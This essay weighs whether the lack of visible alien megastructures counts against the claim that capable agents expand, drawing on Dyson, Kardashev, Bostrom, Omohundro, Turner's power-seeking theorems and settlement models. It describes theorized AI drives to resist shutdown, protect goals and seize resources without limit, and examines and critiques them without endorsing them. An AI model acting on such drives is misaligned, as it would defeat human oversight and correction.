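# What the absence of visible alien megastructures says about whether advanced agents expand

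## The empty sky and the claim that advanced agents expand

Astroengineering refers to artificial works large enough to change how a star or galaxy looks from far away. The standard example is the Dyson sphere, a collection of structures that orbit a star and intercept its light. Astronomers have looked for such works in infrared surveys since the 1980s, and nobody has confirmed one. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued, for reasons unrelated to astronomy, that almost any sufficiently capable agent would keep gathering matter and energy with no natural stopping point. If they are right, and if capable civilizations are common, some of the stars or galaxies in those surveys should show signs of astroengineering. The lack of confirmed examples may count against the claim about agents, or it may mean only that capable civilizations are rare, arose late, or are hard to see.

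### Fermi's question

Before any of these surveys, in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. He published nothing about it, and his companions later remembered the wording differently, but his reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The Galaxy is so old that a species able to travel between stars has had plenty of time to get here. The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the signs that alien technology might leave, cites estimates that a species moving well below the speed of light could explore the galactic disk in 50 million to one billion years.

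Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that we are alone. They reasoned that spreading through the Galaxy should be quick, especially with spacecraft that mine each new star system and build copies of themselves, yet nobody has found probes or traces of visitors on Earth. Vidal and colleagues call this argument flawed, because hardly anyone has searched systematically for such traces, and because a civilization that never came here might still be detectable. The lack of searching is a good objection when it comes to small dead machines in the asteroid belt, but it has much less force for rebuilt stars, whose altered light would reach any telescope pointed the right way.

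### Dyson's infrared stars

Physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for signs of alien megastructures in 1960, in a one-page report in *Science*. A year earlier, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested that astronomers listen for radio signals, which works only if somebody is transmitting. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), Dyson wanted a search that could succeed even with beings who had no interest in talking.

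Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* argues that industrial development takes a tiny fraction of a star's life, so any beings we notice have probably had their technology for millions of years and have grown to the limit of their supplies of matter and energy. For a solar system like ours, he put that limit at the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10³⁰ grams, and the whole output of the Sun, 4 × 10²⁶ watts. To show that this was not absurd, he calculated that growth of 1 percent a year would multiply population and industry by 10¹² in about 3,000 years, and that taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, a layer two or three metres thick, which he thought enough for comfortable habitats and all the machinery.

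The shell would hide the star from ordinary view but give off as much power as the star, at a much lower temperature that Dyson put at 200 to 300 kelvin. An object at that temperature glows in the infrared, at wavelengths around 10 microns. The Earth's atmosphere is transparent between 8 and 12 microns, so telescopes on the ground could begin the search. Dyson thought a scan of the whole sky was probably beyond the detectors of his day, and suggested starting with visible stars that gave off too much infrared. This could happen if the builders had run short of matter and covered only part of the star, or had enclosed one member of a double star.

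Dyson hedged his argument unevenly. Early in his report he says that he is not predicting our own future, only describing what may have happened elsewhere. A few paragraphs later he expects any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrializing, "barring accidents". He relies on Malthus's claim that populations grow until supplies run out, but gives no argument that this still holds for a species able to dismantle planets. According to Centauri Dreams, he told an interviewer in 2008 that the sphere had been "a little joke". The energy accounting is sound for any builder, but the forecast that everyone will build is much shakier, and Dyson seems to have put less weight on it than many of the people who cite him.

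Dyson wrote of an "artificial biosphere" and described a shell. The name "Dyson sphere" came later, and most writers now use it to mean a swarm of separate structures on their own orbits. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces the idea to science fiction of the 1930s, before Dyson wrote about it.

### Kardashev's scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations by the power available to them. He wanted to know how much information a civilization could send across the Galaxy by radio, which depends on how much energy it can spend. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reproduces his three definitions. The table lists them with the power in watts and, in the last column, Kardashev's estimate of how long humanity would need to reach each level if its energy use grew by 1 percent a year.

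| Type | Kardashev's description | Power | Years from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Close to the level of the Earth in 1964 | about 4 × 10¹² W | 0 |
| II | "capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star" | about 4 × 10²⁶ W | 3,200 |
| III | "in possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy" | about 4 × 10³⁷ W | 5,800 |

The 5,800-year figure cannot be a forecast, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, but it does show how quickly compound growth outpaces any possible travel. Carl Sagan suggested a second version of the scale, moving the first level up to 10¹⁶ watts and adding decimal values between levels. Humanity used about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts in 2015, roughly one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output, which puts it a little above 0.7 on Sagan's version.

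The word "capable" in Kardashev's definition is ambiguous. A civilization that could enclose its star but chose not to would count as Type II under his wording, yet an infrared telescope would detect nothing unusual. Searches can test only for power that a civilization uses, so astronomers who look for waste heat, the low-grade energy left over after use, usually take Type II and Type III to mean civilizations that use about the whole output of a star or a galaxy.

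Nobody has confirmed an alien megastructure, though astronomers have searched among both stars and whole galaxies. IRAS, the first satellite to map the whole sky in the infrared, launched in 1983 and found hundreds of thousands of sources. In remarks published by OpenMind, Dyson attributed them to young stars still wrapped in the dust that formed them, and saw no reason to suppose that any was artificial. He added that the infrared search had failed because nature makes so many infrared sources. This is different from finding no sources at all, and it is why a few ambiguous candidates have always remained. Later searches have looked deeper, but Vidal and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat the first accepted sign of alien technology as a future event.

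### The convergence thesis

The claim that advanced agents expand comes from people who were thinking about machines on Earth. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot, which has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and a reason to take more hardware, because that would help it play better. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that AIs "will want to acquire basic resources (space, time, free energy and matter)", because more of these helps with almost any goal. Free energy here means energy that can still do work.

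Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An agent's final goals are those it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are those it wants as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that "several instrumental values" would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed self-preservation, protecting one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he noted that most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns without feeling a drive to do so.

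Two of Bostrom's imaginary agents have no values in common, but both would want the energy of a nearby star. One wants only to calculate the decimals of pi forever, and the other wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. The first needs power to run its processors and the second needs it to mine and bend metal, so more power lets each do more of the only thing it cares about.

Bostrom extended this argument to space. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe (an automatic spacecraft that copies itself), a single successful launch could give it access to a large part of the observable universe. He wrote that the likely result would be a sphere of infrastructure growing at some fraction of the speed of light, provided the agent has no serious rivals and the space it moves into is uninhabited. He also warned that such an agent's aims may be predictable while its particular actions are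 not, so the thesis alone does not imply that it would enclose stars.

Dyson and Bostrom give different reasons for expansion. Dyson's builders spread because their population grows, so his argument doesn't apply to a species that keeps its numbers steady. Bostrom's agent would want the next star even if it were the only one of its kind, which makes his newer argument harder to escape, if it is right. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the version in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The claim also varies in strength. Omohundro applied it to almost all goals, while Bostrom's formal statement covers only "many" agents, which could be a minority.

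### The inference

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, applied Omohundro and Bostrom's arguments about superintelligent machines to alien life. Olson granted for the sake of argument that advanced aliens might mostly be monks with no interest in worldly gain. Some of them might still carelessly build a superintelligent machine, and if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, such accidents could be among the largest visible things in the universe. Olson still called the result a "civilization" but admitted that the word hardly fits.

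Written out, the argument from the empty sky runs as follows.

1. Capable agents usually expand, taking over the matter and energy of one star system after another.
2. Capable agents have arisen often, in places and at times from which their light could have reached us by now.
3. Expansion of this sort would be visible to the surveys that astronomers have made.
4. Those surveys show nothing of the kind.
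5. So at least one of these premises is false.

"Usually" and "often" make this an argument about probabilities. Suppose ten capable civilizations had arisen within view, each with an independent, even chance of expanding. The chance that none of them expanded would be about one in a thousand. If there had been only one, the chance would be one in two, and the empty sky would be very weak evidence. Vidal and colleagues stress that a single civilization that set out to fill the Galaxy would be enough, so if capable agents were very common, premise 1 would conflict with what we see even if "usually" were weakened to "now and then".

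Premise 1 can be false even if the convergence thesis is true, because the thesis covers only what agents would have reason to seek, and premise 1 is the further claim that they manage to get it. Bostrom himself allowed that agents without efficient interstellar technology may find that expansion takes more resources than it is worth, and that the presence of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands. A Galaxy full of agents who want every star but lack the means to reach them would look just like ours.

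The case for premise 2 is mostly that there has been enough time. Vidal and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that about three quarters of the stars in the part of the Galaxy thought suitable for complex life are older than the Sun. But we don't know how often technology arose around them. If some early step on the way to technology is nearly impossible (whichever step blocks the way is called the Great Filter), premise 2 is false and the sky is empty for a reason unrelated to what capable agents want.

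Premise 3 depends on what expanding agents would do with a star and whether they would mind being seen. Olson thinks the largest cases should be hard to miss, because agents that can occupy a whole galaxy can probably reach the next one, so we should expect to see large regions of altered galaxies more often than a single altered galaxy. But that assumes our instruments can detect the changes. Even premise 4 is less certain than it looks, since a dusty young star and a half-built Dyson swarm can both appear as a point of light with more infrared than expected.

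The question is therefore which premise to reject. Logic alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how plausible each premise was before anyone searched the sky and on how much our telescopes would have missed.

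## How the argument runs from wanting resources to capturing starlight

The premise that capable agents usually take over one star system after another is the conclusion of a longer argument. Omohundro and Bostrom supplied most of its steps. Any step could fail while the others held, and some failures would leave far fewer visible megastructures than others.

### The steps

Omohundro assumes only that an intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. His claim that more resources help with almost any goal is close to a truism if the resources are free, and he gave it a single sentence in his 2008 talk. He spent much longer on why a system would act on it consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles burning fuel, and other agents can take its money through bets it gladly accepts.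 Competitors exploit only the inconsistencies they have found so far, but a system able to rewrite itself would look for all of them and fix those worth the effort. It would also protect its goals from change. This stability matters even more for colonizing other stars than it does on Earth, because colonization is slow and an agent whose goals drifted every few centuries could launch a fleet and then lose interest in it.

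The second step is that better technology turns more of the world into usable resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text from Omohundro's website, gives solar and fusion energy as examples, and adds that an efficiency improvement uses resources once but brings benefits for as long as the system lasts. Bostrom is more cautious. "An agent may often have instrumental reasons to seek better technology," he writes, but he weighs the benefits against the effort of obtaining the technology, learning to use it and fitting it in with everything else. Handloom weavers, for example, had good reasons to oppose the mechanized loom. He makes a firmer claim only about what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can settle policy for its whole world. A superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect whatever helps it shape the world,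 probably including self-copying spacecraft. Even then, a footnote lists reasons to abstain: the singleton may have no use for a technology, may find that it takes too many resources, may have values or promises that forbid it, or may fear that it would help rebels. That last reason seems likely to apply to self-copying spacecraft, which carry an agent's full powers far beyond its supervision.

Bostrom calls resource acquisition "another common emergent instrumental goal". He argues that a superintelligence with mature technology could use extra matter and energy to think faster and for longer, to create more lives (physical or simulated), or to build backups and defences, and that "such projects could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources." People pile up wealth largely for status, mates and influence, but he considers it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence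 without a social life would therefore stop once it had enough to run its own mind.

Self-copying probes reduce the resources needed for expansion to "the one-off cost of building and launching a single successful self-reproducing probe", so Bostrom thinks expansion could be worthwhile even if the agent valued the extra resources very little. I think the argument depends mostly on this step, because it explains how a weak preference could have an enormous effect. This step also relies on engineering more than the others do, since it assumes that the journeys are feasible and require few resources.

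Bostrom's passage stops at a growing sphere of "infrastructure", and readers mostly supply for themselves the last step, from spreading out to capturing starlight. Most of the free energy being released in a galaxy comes from stars, so an agent that wants free energy has a clear reason to capture it before it escapes into space. Whether enclosing the star is the best way to do this is a separate question.

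Bostrom's conclusion holds for "an extremely wide range of possible final goals a superintelligent singleton could have", which leaves some goals out and assumes a singleton. Agents may stay at home if spaceflight takes too many resources or if they have rivals. A late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach, but that can't explain an empty sky, because the early starters' works would be visible. Of his points about rivals, only the vaguer one, that the possible existence of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning, could explain it.

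### Nearly all, most, or some

Bostrom introduces his thesis with "almost any intelligent agent" but weakens this to "many" in the formal statement a few lines later. The difference matters a great deal to an astronomer, though hardly at all to somebody deciding whether to worry about one machine. The table gives the chance that no capable agent expands if each one independently has a 99, 60 or 1 percent chance of expanding.

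| Strength of the claim | Share that expand | 1 agent in view | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every agent expands | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10²⁰ | practically zero |
| Most do | 60% | 2 in 5 | about 1 in 9,500 | practically zero |
| At least some do | 1% | 99 in 100 | 9 in 10 | about 1 in 23,000 |

If nearly every agent expands, each place where a capable agent arose long enough ago should now be the centre of a rebuilt region, and the number of regions would be close to the number of civilizations. If most do, the rebuilt regions would still outnumber the quiet civilizations between them. If only a few do, the typical capable civilization leaves its stars alone, and the sky looks natural except for rare patches, which could be huge because an expander keeps growing. Olson's monks, whose badly designed machines occasionally escape and spread, fit this third case.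 An empty sky is strong evidence against the claim that nearly every agent expands if even a few capable agents have arisen, but it is little evidence against the claim that only a few expand unless hundreds or more have arisen.

Assuming that civilizations are independent makes the silence look like stronger evidence than it is. If the convergence thesis is right, agents expand for shared reasons, and if it is wrong, it is probably wrong for many of them at once, perhaps because probes never work. Ten silent civilizations would then be closer to one test than to ten.

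### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace the intuition with mathematics. They work with Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states and a rule for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a plan that collects the most reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues keep the states and the rule fixed and ask what optimal policies do as the rewards vary.

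In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between going left, where there is one state it can stay in permanently, and going right, where there are two. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes right better. The reverse swap doesn't always work, because one of the permanent states on the right has no counterpart on the left. So among all rearrangements of the same rewards, at least as many favor right as favor left. The theorems use "most reward functions" in this sense, counting all rearrangements equally, though a footnote concedes that some may be likelier than others in practice.

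They measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the best total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state that offers two resting places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In general, *n* resting places give *n*/(*n* + 1), so ten give 0.91 and a thousand give 0.999. If each new star is one more option of this sort, the thousandth still adds some power, but so little that a probe is worth sending only if it uses almost no resources.

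The strongest result is about survival. An agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future will, for most reward functions in this sense, avoid a state it can never leave, such as being switched off. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to stay away from the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's real score. None of the theorems concerns matter or energy. Turner and colleagues only "conjecture" that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies "tend to seek power by accumulating resources", and they expect their conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies in finite settings.

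Wanting to keep options open doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to launch probes. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. An untouched planet is rather like the vase. An agent that could launch its probes next century keeps that option by waiting, so wanting options gives it a reason to be *able* to expand, but not yet to do so. The reason to act is that waiting also destroys options, because starlight escapes, distant galaxies drift out of reach, and a rival may get there first. That seems a good argument for expansion, but it comes from physics and strategy rather than from the theorems.

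*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the earlier results from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures that can be steered towards different outcomes by changing their settings, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. So it is no longer much of an objection that real agents are imperfect, but the results still give every rearrangement equal weight.

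### Worth having and worth getting

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks that Bostrom's definition hides a bad inference from the claim that resources would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he is not at all likely to try, because he values the money less than the time it would take. The usual reply is that everything would take a superintelligence little time or effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply tacitly assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

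He then tests the second claim on an agent he calls Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Every possible world is equally likely to please her, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the others. In any one-off choice between two acts, however elaborate, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, so she has no bias towards resources or technology. Among three or more acts, she leans towards those that leave less to chance. In a series of decisions, she leans towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that lead to more choices. For example, if she is offered ten equally uncertain prizes, one a day, and can take each or wait for the next, the chance that she takes the first is one in ten. Gallow concludes that the thesis has "grains of truth" but "is mostly false".

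How much this weakens the argument depends on the random draw. The even odds in a one-off choice are unsurprising, because resources are useful for improving later choices and a one-off choice has none. A more serious problem is that random desires have no pattern. If Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, that is no reason to expect her to like one with a million and one. Gallow chose this deliberately. He takes Bostrom's claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal at face value, so he does not favour some goals over others. But Bostrom also allows that an alien shaped by evolution would probably have motives to do with food, injury and offspring, and offspring come in quantities. The random draw is therefore a poor model of biological civilizations, at least. It may be a better model of machines that nobody designed with care, and in that case the two sides disagree about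 where goals come from.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges the argument's use of "promote". An argument that resources promote nearly every goal must explain what promoting a goal is. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an act fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of Bostrom's conclusion. For example, a thousandth star might raise an agent's chance of success only slightly above 99.9999 percent. If any increase counts as promoting the goal, nearly everything promotes it, and it is hard to say why the agent should choose to capture another star in particular.

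### Where the chain could break

A bounded goal is one that an agent can finish. Gallow's example is a machine whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would be irrational for it because you would wait longer. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, which could go on acquiring resources forever to check and recheck its count "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". The two cases are compatible because a deadline or a small dislike of the effort is enough to stop an agent that would otherwise have no reason to stop. If every capable agent had a bounded goal and some such reason to stop, we would see no megastructures, not even Dyson spheres around home stars, because goals like these don't require a star's energy. But this would have to be true of nearly every agent. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*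 lists even clearer exceptions to resource-seeking, such as an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, and calls them rare.

In a footnote, Bostrom answers the seemingly more general objection that agents who discount the future may not expand, since the rewards of a distant star arrive late. Seen from today, a probe launched a hundred million years from now has almost no value, but discounting shrinks the value of the resources spent on it by the same factor. There is therefore no date after which an expanding agent would decide to stop.

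He adds that this holds up to a constant factor, and that constant is the important part for explaining the empty sky. Say a probe costs *c*, brings in resources worth *v* after a delay of *d* years, and the agent discounts at a rate *r*. It will launch only if *v*·e^(−*rd*) is greater than *c*. As Bostrom says, the launch date doesn't affect this condition, but the delay does. Suppose a star is worth a trillion times the cost of the probe. With a delay of a century, the agent stays home only if it discounts at more than about 28 percent a year, and with a delay of a thousand years the threshold is about 2.8 percent. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a rate of roughly a thousandth of a percent is already too high. So modest impatience would stop an agent from crossing between galaxies, but only extreme impatience would keep it from the nearest stars. Its own star would return resources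 soonest. If all agents discounted at ordinary rates, widely spread rebuilt regions would thus be rare, but we could still find individual rebuilt stars and perhaps whole rebuilt galaxies.

Risk aversion can favour expansion or oppose it. In economics it often means only that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and such an agent still wants the next star if sending a probe takes few enough resources. An agent afraid of disaster has a reason to spread, because a civilization around one star can lose everything at once, and Bostrom lists backups and defences among the uses for extra resources. An agent afraid of its own copies has a reason to stay put, since a probe that changes on the way could come back as a rival. Gallow's bias towards leaving less to chance is different from risk aversion, because it holds for agents with no dislike of risk. Fear of copies could explain why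 galaxies show no megastructures only if it outweighed the reasons to spread almost everywhere. Even then, it would give an agent no reason to leave its home star's light uncaptured, because the agent can supervise its machines there.

Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet would have reason to expand. It could use resources from the rest of the cosmos to work out better uses for its planet and to build stronger defences around it. Because acquiring more keeps getting easier, he thinks this "might well continue indefinitely" even with steeply declining returns. Distance weakens this argument, because the benefits have to reach the home planet. An answer computed a thousand light years away takes a thousand years to arrive, and beyond some distance a new fortress would not help protect the planet. Such an agent might well stop after a few hundred stars, and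 a survey of galaxies would miss a rebuilt patch that small. It could also enclose its own star without darkening its planet. Dyson put his shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, where it would leave the Earth in full daylight and still catch nearly all the sunlight that now escapes.

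## How fast a civilization could fill a galaxy

The argument from the empty sky assumes that agents who set out to fill a galaxy could have finished by now. If that took longer than the Galaxy has existed, we would expect to see no megastructures even if every capable agent were expanding as fast as it could. Published estimates of the time needed range from 650,000 years to more than the age of the Galaxy. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how long settlers wait between journeys, and ship speed matters less.

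### Hart and Tipler

Hart calculated in 1975 that ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ship at that speed would take about a million years to cross it.

| Speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years | Share of 10 billion years |
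|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 1 million years | 0.01% |
| A hundredth | 10 million years | 0.1% |
| A thousandth | 100 million years | 1% |
| A ten-thousandth (roughly Voyager 1) | 1 billion years | 10% |

Settlers who stopped at a star every ten light-years would cross the galaxy in 10,000 hops. At a hundredth of light speed, each hop lasts 1,000 years. If settlers also need 1,000 years at each star before they can launch again, the crossing takes 20 million years instead of 10 million. For it to take 10 billion years, each stop would have to last about a million years. Filling in the stars behind the front adds little time, because the number of settled stars grows by doubling, and one becomes 100 billion in fewer than 40 doublings.

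Tipler replaced Hart's travellers with machines in 1980. He restated the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), imagining a computer with human-level intelligence on a rocket no better than ours. It reaches the nearest star in 40,000 years, builds several copies of itself from asteroids and sends them on. He wrote that every star system in the Galaxy would have a probe within 100 million years, or within a few million if the rockets reached a tenth of light speed, "all for the cost of a single probe". The 100-million-year figure looks too low. A rocket that takes 40,000 years to cover the four light-years to the nearest star would travel about 10,000 light-years in 100 million years, a tenth of the way across the Galaxy. The crossing would take about a billion years unless something besides the engines helped to spread the probes. That is still only a tenth of the Galaxy's age,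 so the correction barely weakens his conclusion.

How fast probes could fill a galaxy depends heavily on whether they can copy themselves. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* simulates probes that cannot. In its simulation, four probes that each carry four smaller ones take 1.16 billion years to visit 400 million stars, less than half a percent of the Galaxy.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a single solar system could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and automate any task. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak that makes more acorns, so they chose 30 grams for a self-copying machine, including its artificial intelligence. They kept a 500-ton design from 1980 as an upper limit on the machine's mass.

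The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn it into thin collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury. The extra power speeds up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight falling on a collector arrives at Mercury as usable power;
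- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet;
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors;
- turning the material into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

The loop is so fast because sunlight is very strong at Mercury's distance. These figures imply that a collector gathers enough energy in about three days to produce its replacement. Nearly all of the five-year cycle is therefore processing time, and each cycle multiplies the collecting area several hundredfold. If processing took fifty years, the same arithmetic would give a total of about two centuries. Armstrong and Sandberg seem right that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works.

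The collectors then power fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns or lasers, so each probe carries fuel only for braking. The table shows how long the swarm would take to collect enough energy to launch probes to every reachable galaxy, for three kinds of braking rocket.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed, share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram machines | Time with 500-ton machines |
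|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title of "Eternity in Six Hours" is the longest of the 30-gram cases. Armstrong and Sandberg also did the calculation in reverse and found that civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached ours by now, which limits how often expanding civilizations can have arisen.

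"Eternity in Six Hours" identifies its assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable. Stopping a 30-gram machine from half the speed of light takes a 31-ton fission rocket, and stopping it from 80 percent would take a 32-million-ton one. At 99 percent of light speed, the plan is to launch 40 probes at each galaxy to be confident that one arrives. A probe's chance of survival falls exponentially with the number of dangerous grains in its path, so ten times as many grains would raise the number of probes needed for the most distant galaxies from 40 to several hundred trillion.

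These problems nearly disappear for a civilization that wants to fill only its own galaxy and is willing to travel at 1 percent of light speed. Using Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency figures, a fission rocket would need about 300 grams of fuel for each kilogram it stops. Dust is far denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies, but each grain would strike with about 120,000 times less energy than at 99 percent of light speed. The slower project would still depend on automation and machines that copy themselves.

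### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Hart and Tipler in papers of 1981 and 1983. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) recounts the dispute. Sagan and Newman assumed that only a well-populated planet would send out ships. They argued that a long-lived civilization must keep its population growth low, so each new colony would wait a very long time before launching ships of its own. Eric Jones had already simulated settlement driven by population growth and found that the front moved at 6 percent of the speed of the ships. Newman and Sagan could reproduce his result, but with lower growth rates the time needed to fill the Milky Way approached or exceeded the galaxy's age. According to Quanta Magazine's summary, fast-growing civilizations might peter out before reaching all the stars. Sagan and Newman also expected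 every civilization to stop colonizing eventually. They calculated that if every civilization stopped within 3 million years, we should not expect any to have colonized the Earth.

The argument depends heavily on population, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object that moving people between stars can hardly relieve crowding at home, so population pressure is a poor guide to when ships would leave. It is an even poorer guide for Tipler's machines, which would move on without any crowding. The 500-ton design that Armstrong and Sandberg use as their upper limit copies itself in 500 years. Such machines would have to pause for about a million years before moving on for the Galaxy to take as long to fill as it has existed.

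In a separate answer to Tipler in 1983, Sagan and Newman argued that self-copying probes would be inherently dangerous and uncontrollable, so nobody would build them. Tipler replied that the same objection applies to radio signals, because nobody can predict how strangers would use the information in them, and to our biological descendants, because we don't know whether they will be good or bad by our standards. The comparison with radio is weak, because a message cannot dismantle a planet unless somebody chooses to act on it.

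Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, used the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations of the silence that require every alien species to behave the same way. Explaining the silence by low population growth is open to this objection, because a single fast-growing species would refute it. Explaining it by the danger of self-copying machines is less open to the objection, because builders with very different aims could all fear losing control of them. But careful builders could reduce that danger by launching probes directly at a huge number of targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose. Two or three generations of copies would then reach nearly every star, leaving few chances for errors or changes of purpose to arise.

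### Letting the stars do the travelling

Nearly all of these calculations treated the stars as fixed, but stars near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second, so a settled star keeps meeting new neighbours. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this motion in simulations of boxes of 10,000 systems suitable for settlement. Each settled system sends a ship to whichever unsettled one it can reach soonest within the ship's range, and the new settlement then does the same. Their standard ship has a range of 10 light-years and travels at a hundredth of light speed. They also allowed for the possibility that only a fraction of systems are worth settling.

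With that range, ships can travel freely from star to star if about 40 percent or more of systems are suitable. If fewer are, settlers must often wait until a suitable star drifts within range. This slows settlement but does not stop it, because the fastest stars carry settlements along at about 100 kilometres per second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate that this motion alone would spread settlements across the Galaxy in 300 million years, however slow the ships. This is a rough estimate because it applies the speeds of stars near the Sun to the whole Galaxy. For the Galaxy to remain unfilled after 10 billion years, each settlement would have to launch ships less than once every 270 million years. At the density of stars around us, that would require ships with a range below 0.07 light-years if every system were suitable, or 0.7 light-years if only one in a hundred were.

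In *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III* (2021), Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues applied the model to a galaxy like the Milky Way with deliberately slow, short-range ships. According to Centauri Dreams, each settlement launches at most once every 100,000 years and keeps its technology for 100 million years. Ships travel up to about 10 light-years at 10 kilometres per second, so the longest trips take 300,000 years. The inner part of the simulated galaxy still filled within a billion years, according to a Gizmodo report that Roughly Daily reprinted. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) assumes even shorter trips, because settlers wait for other stars to pass within 0.22 light-years. They still fill the whole Galaxy in 35 waves over 2 billion years.

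Short-lived settlements change the outcome more than slow ships do. In the 2019 model a settlement dies when it can no longer launch ships. If *T*ₛ is its average lifetime and *T*ₗ the average time between launches, the settled share of suitable systems levels off at

*X* = 1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₛ

The formula gives 90 percent of suitable systems occupied if settlements last ten times as long as the gap between launches, half if they last twice as long, and zero if they usually die out before launching a ship. Settlers did better in the simulations because groups of neighbouring stars could keep resettling one another. In one run, clusters of settled systems persisted, with large empty regions between them, even though the average settlement lasted 125,000 years and the average wait for a launch was 210,000. In a run of this kind, a system had about an 89 percent chance of going at least a million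 years without settlers.

That weakens Hart's inference from the absence of visitors on Earth, since we could be living in one of the gaps. It does less to explain the absence of megastructures, because telescopes could still detect the clusters if settlers there enclosed their stars.

### Untouched or settled

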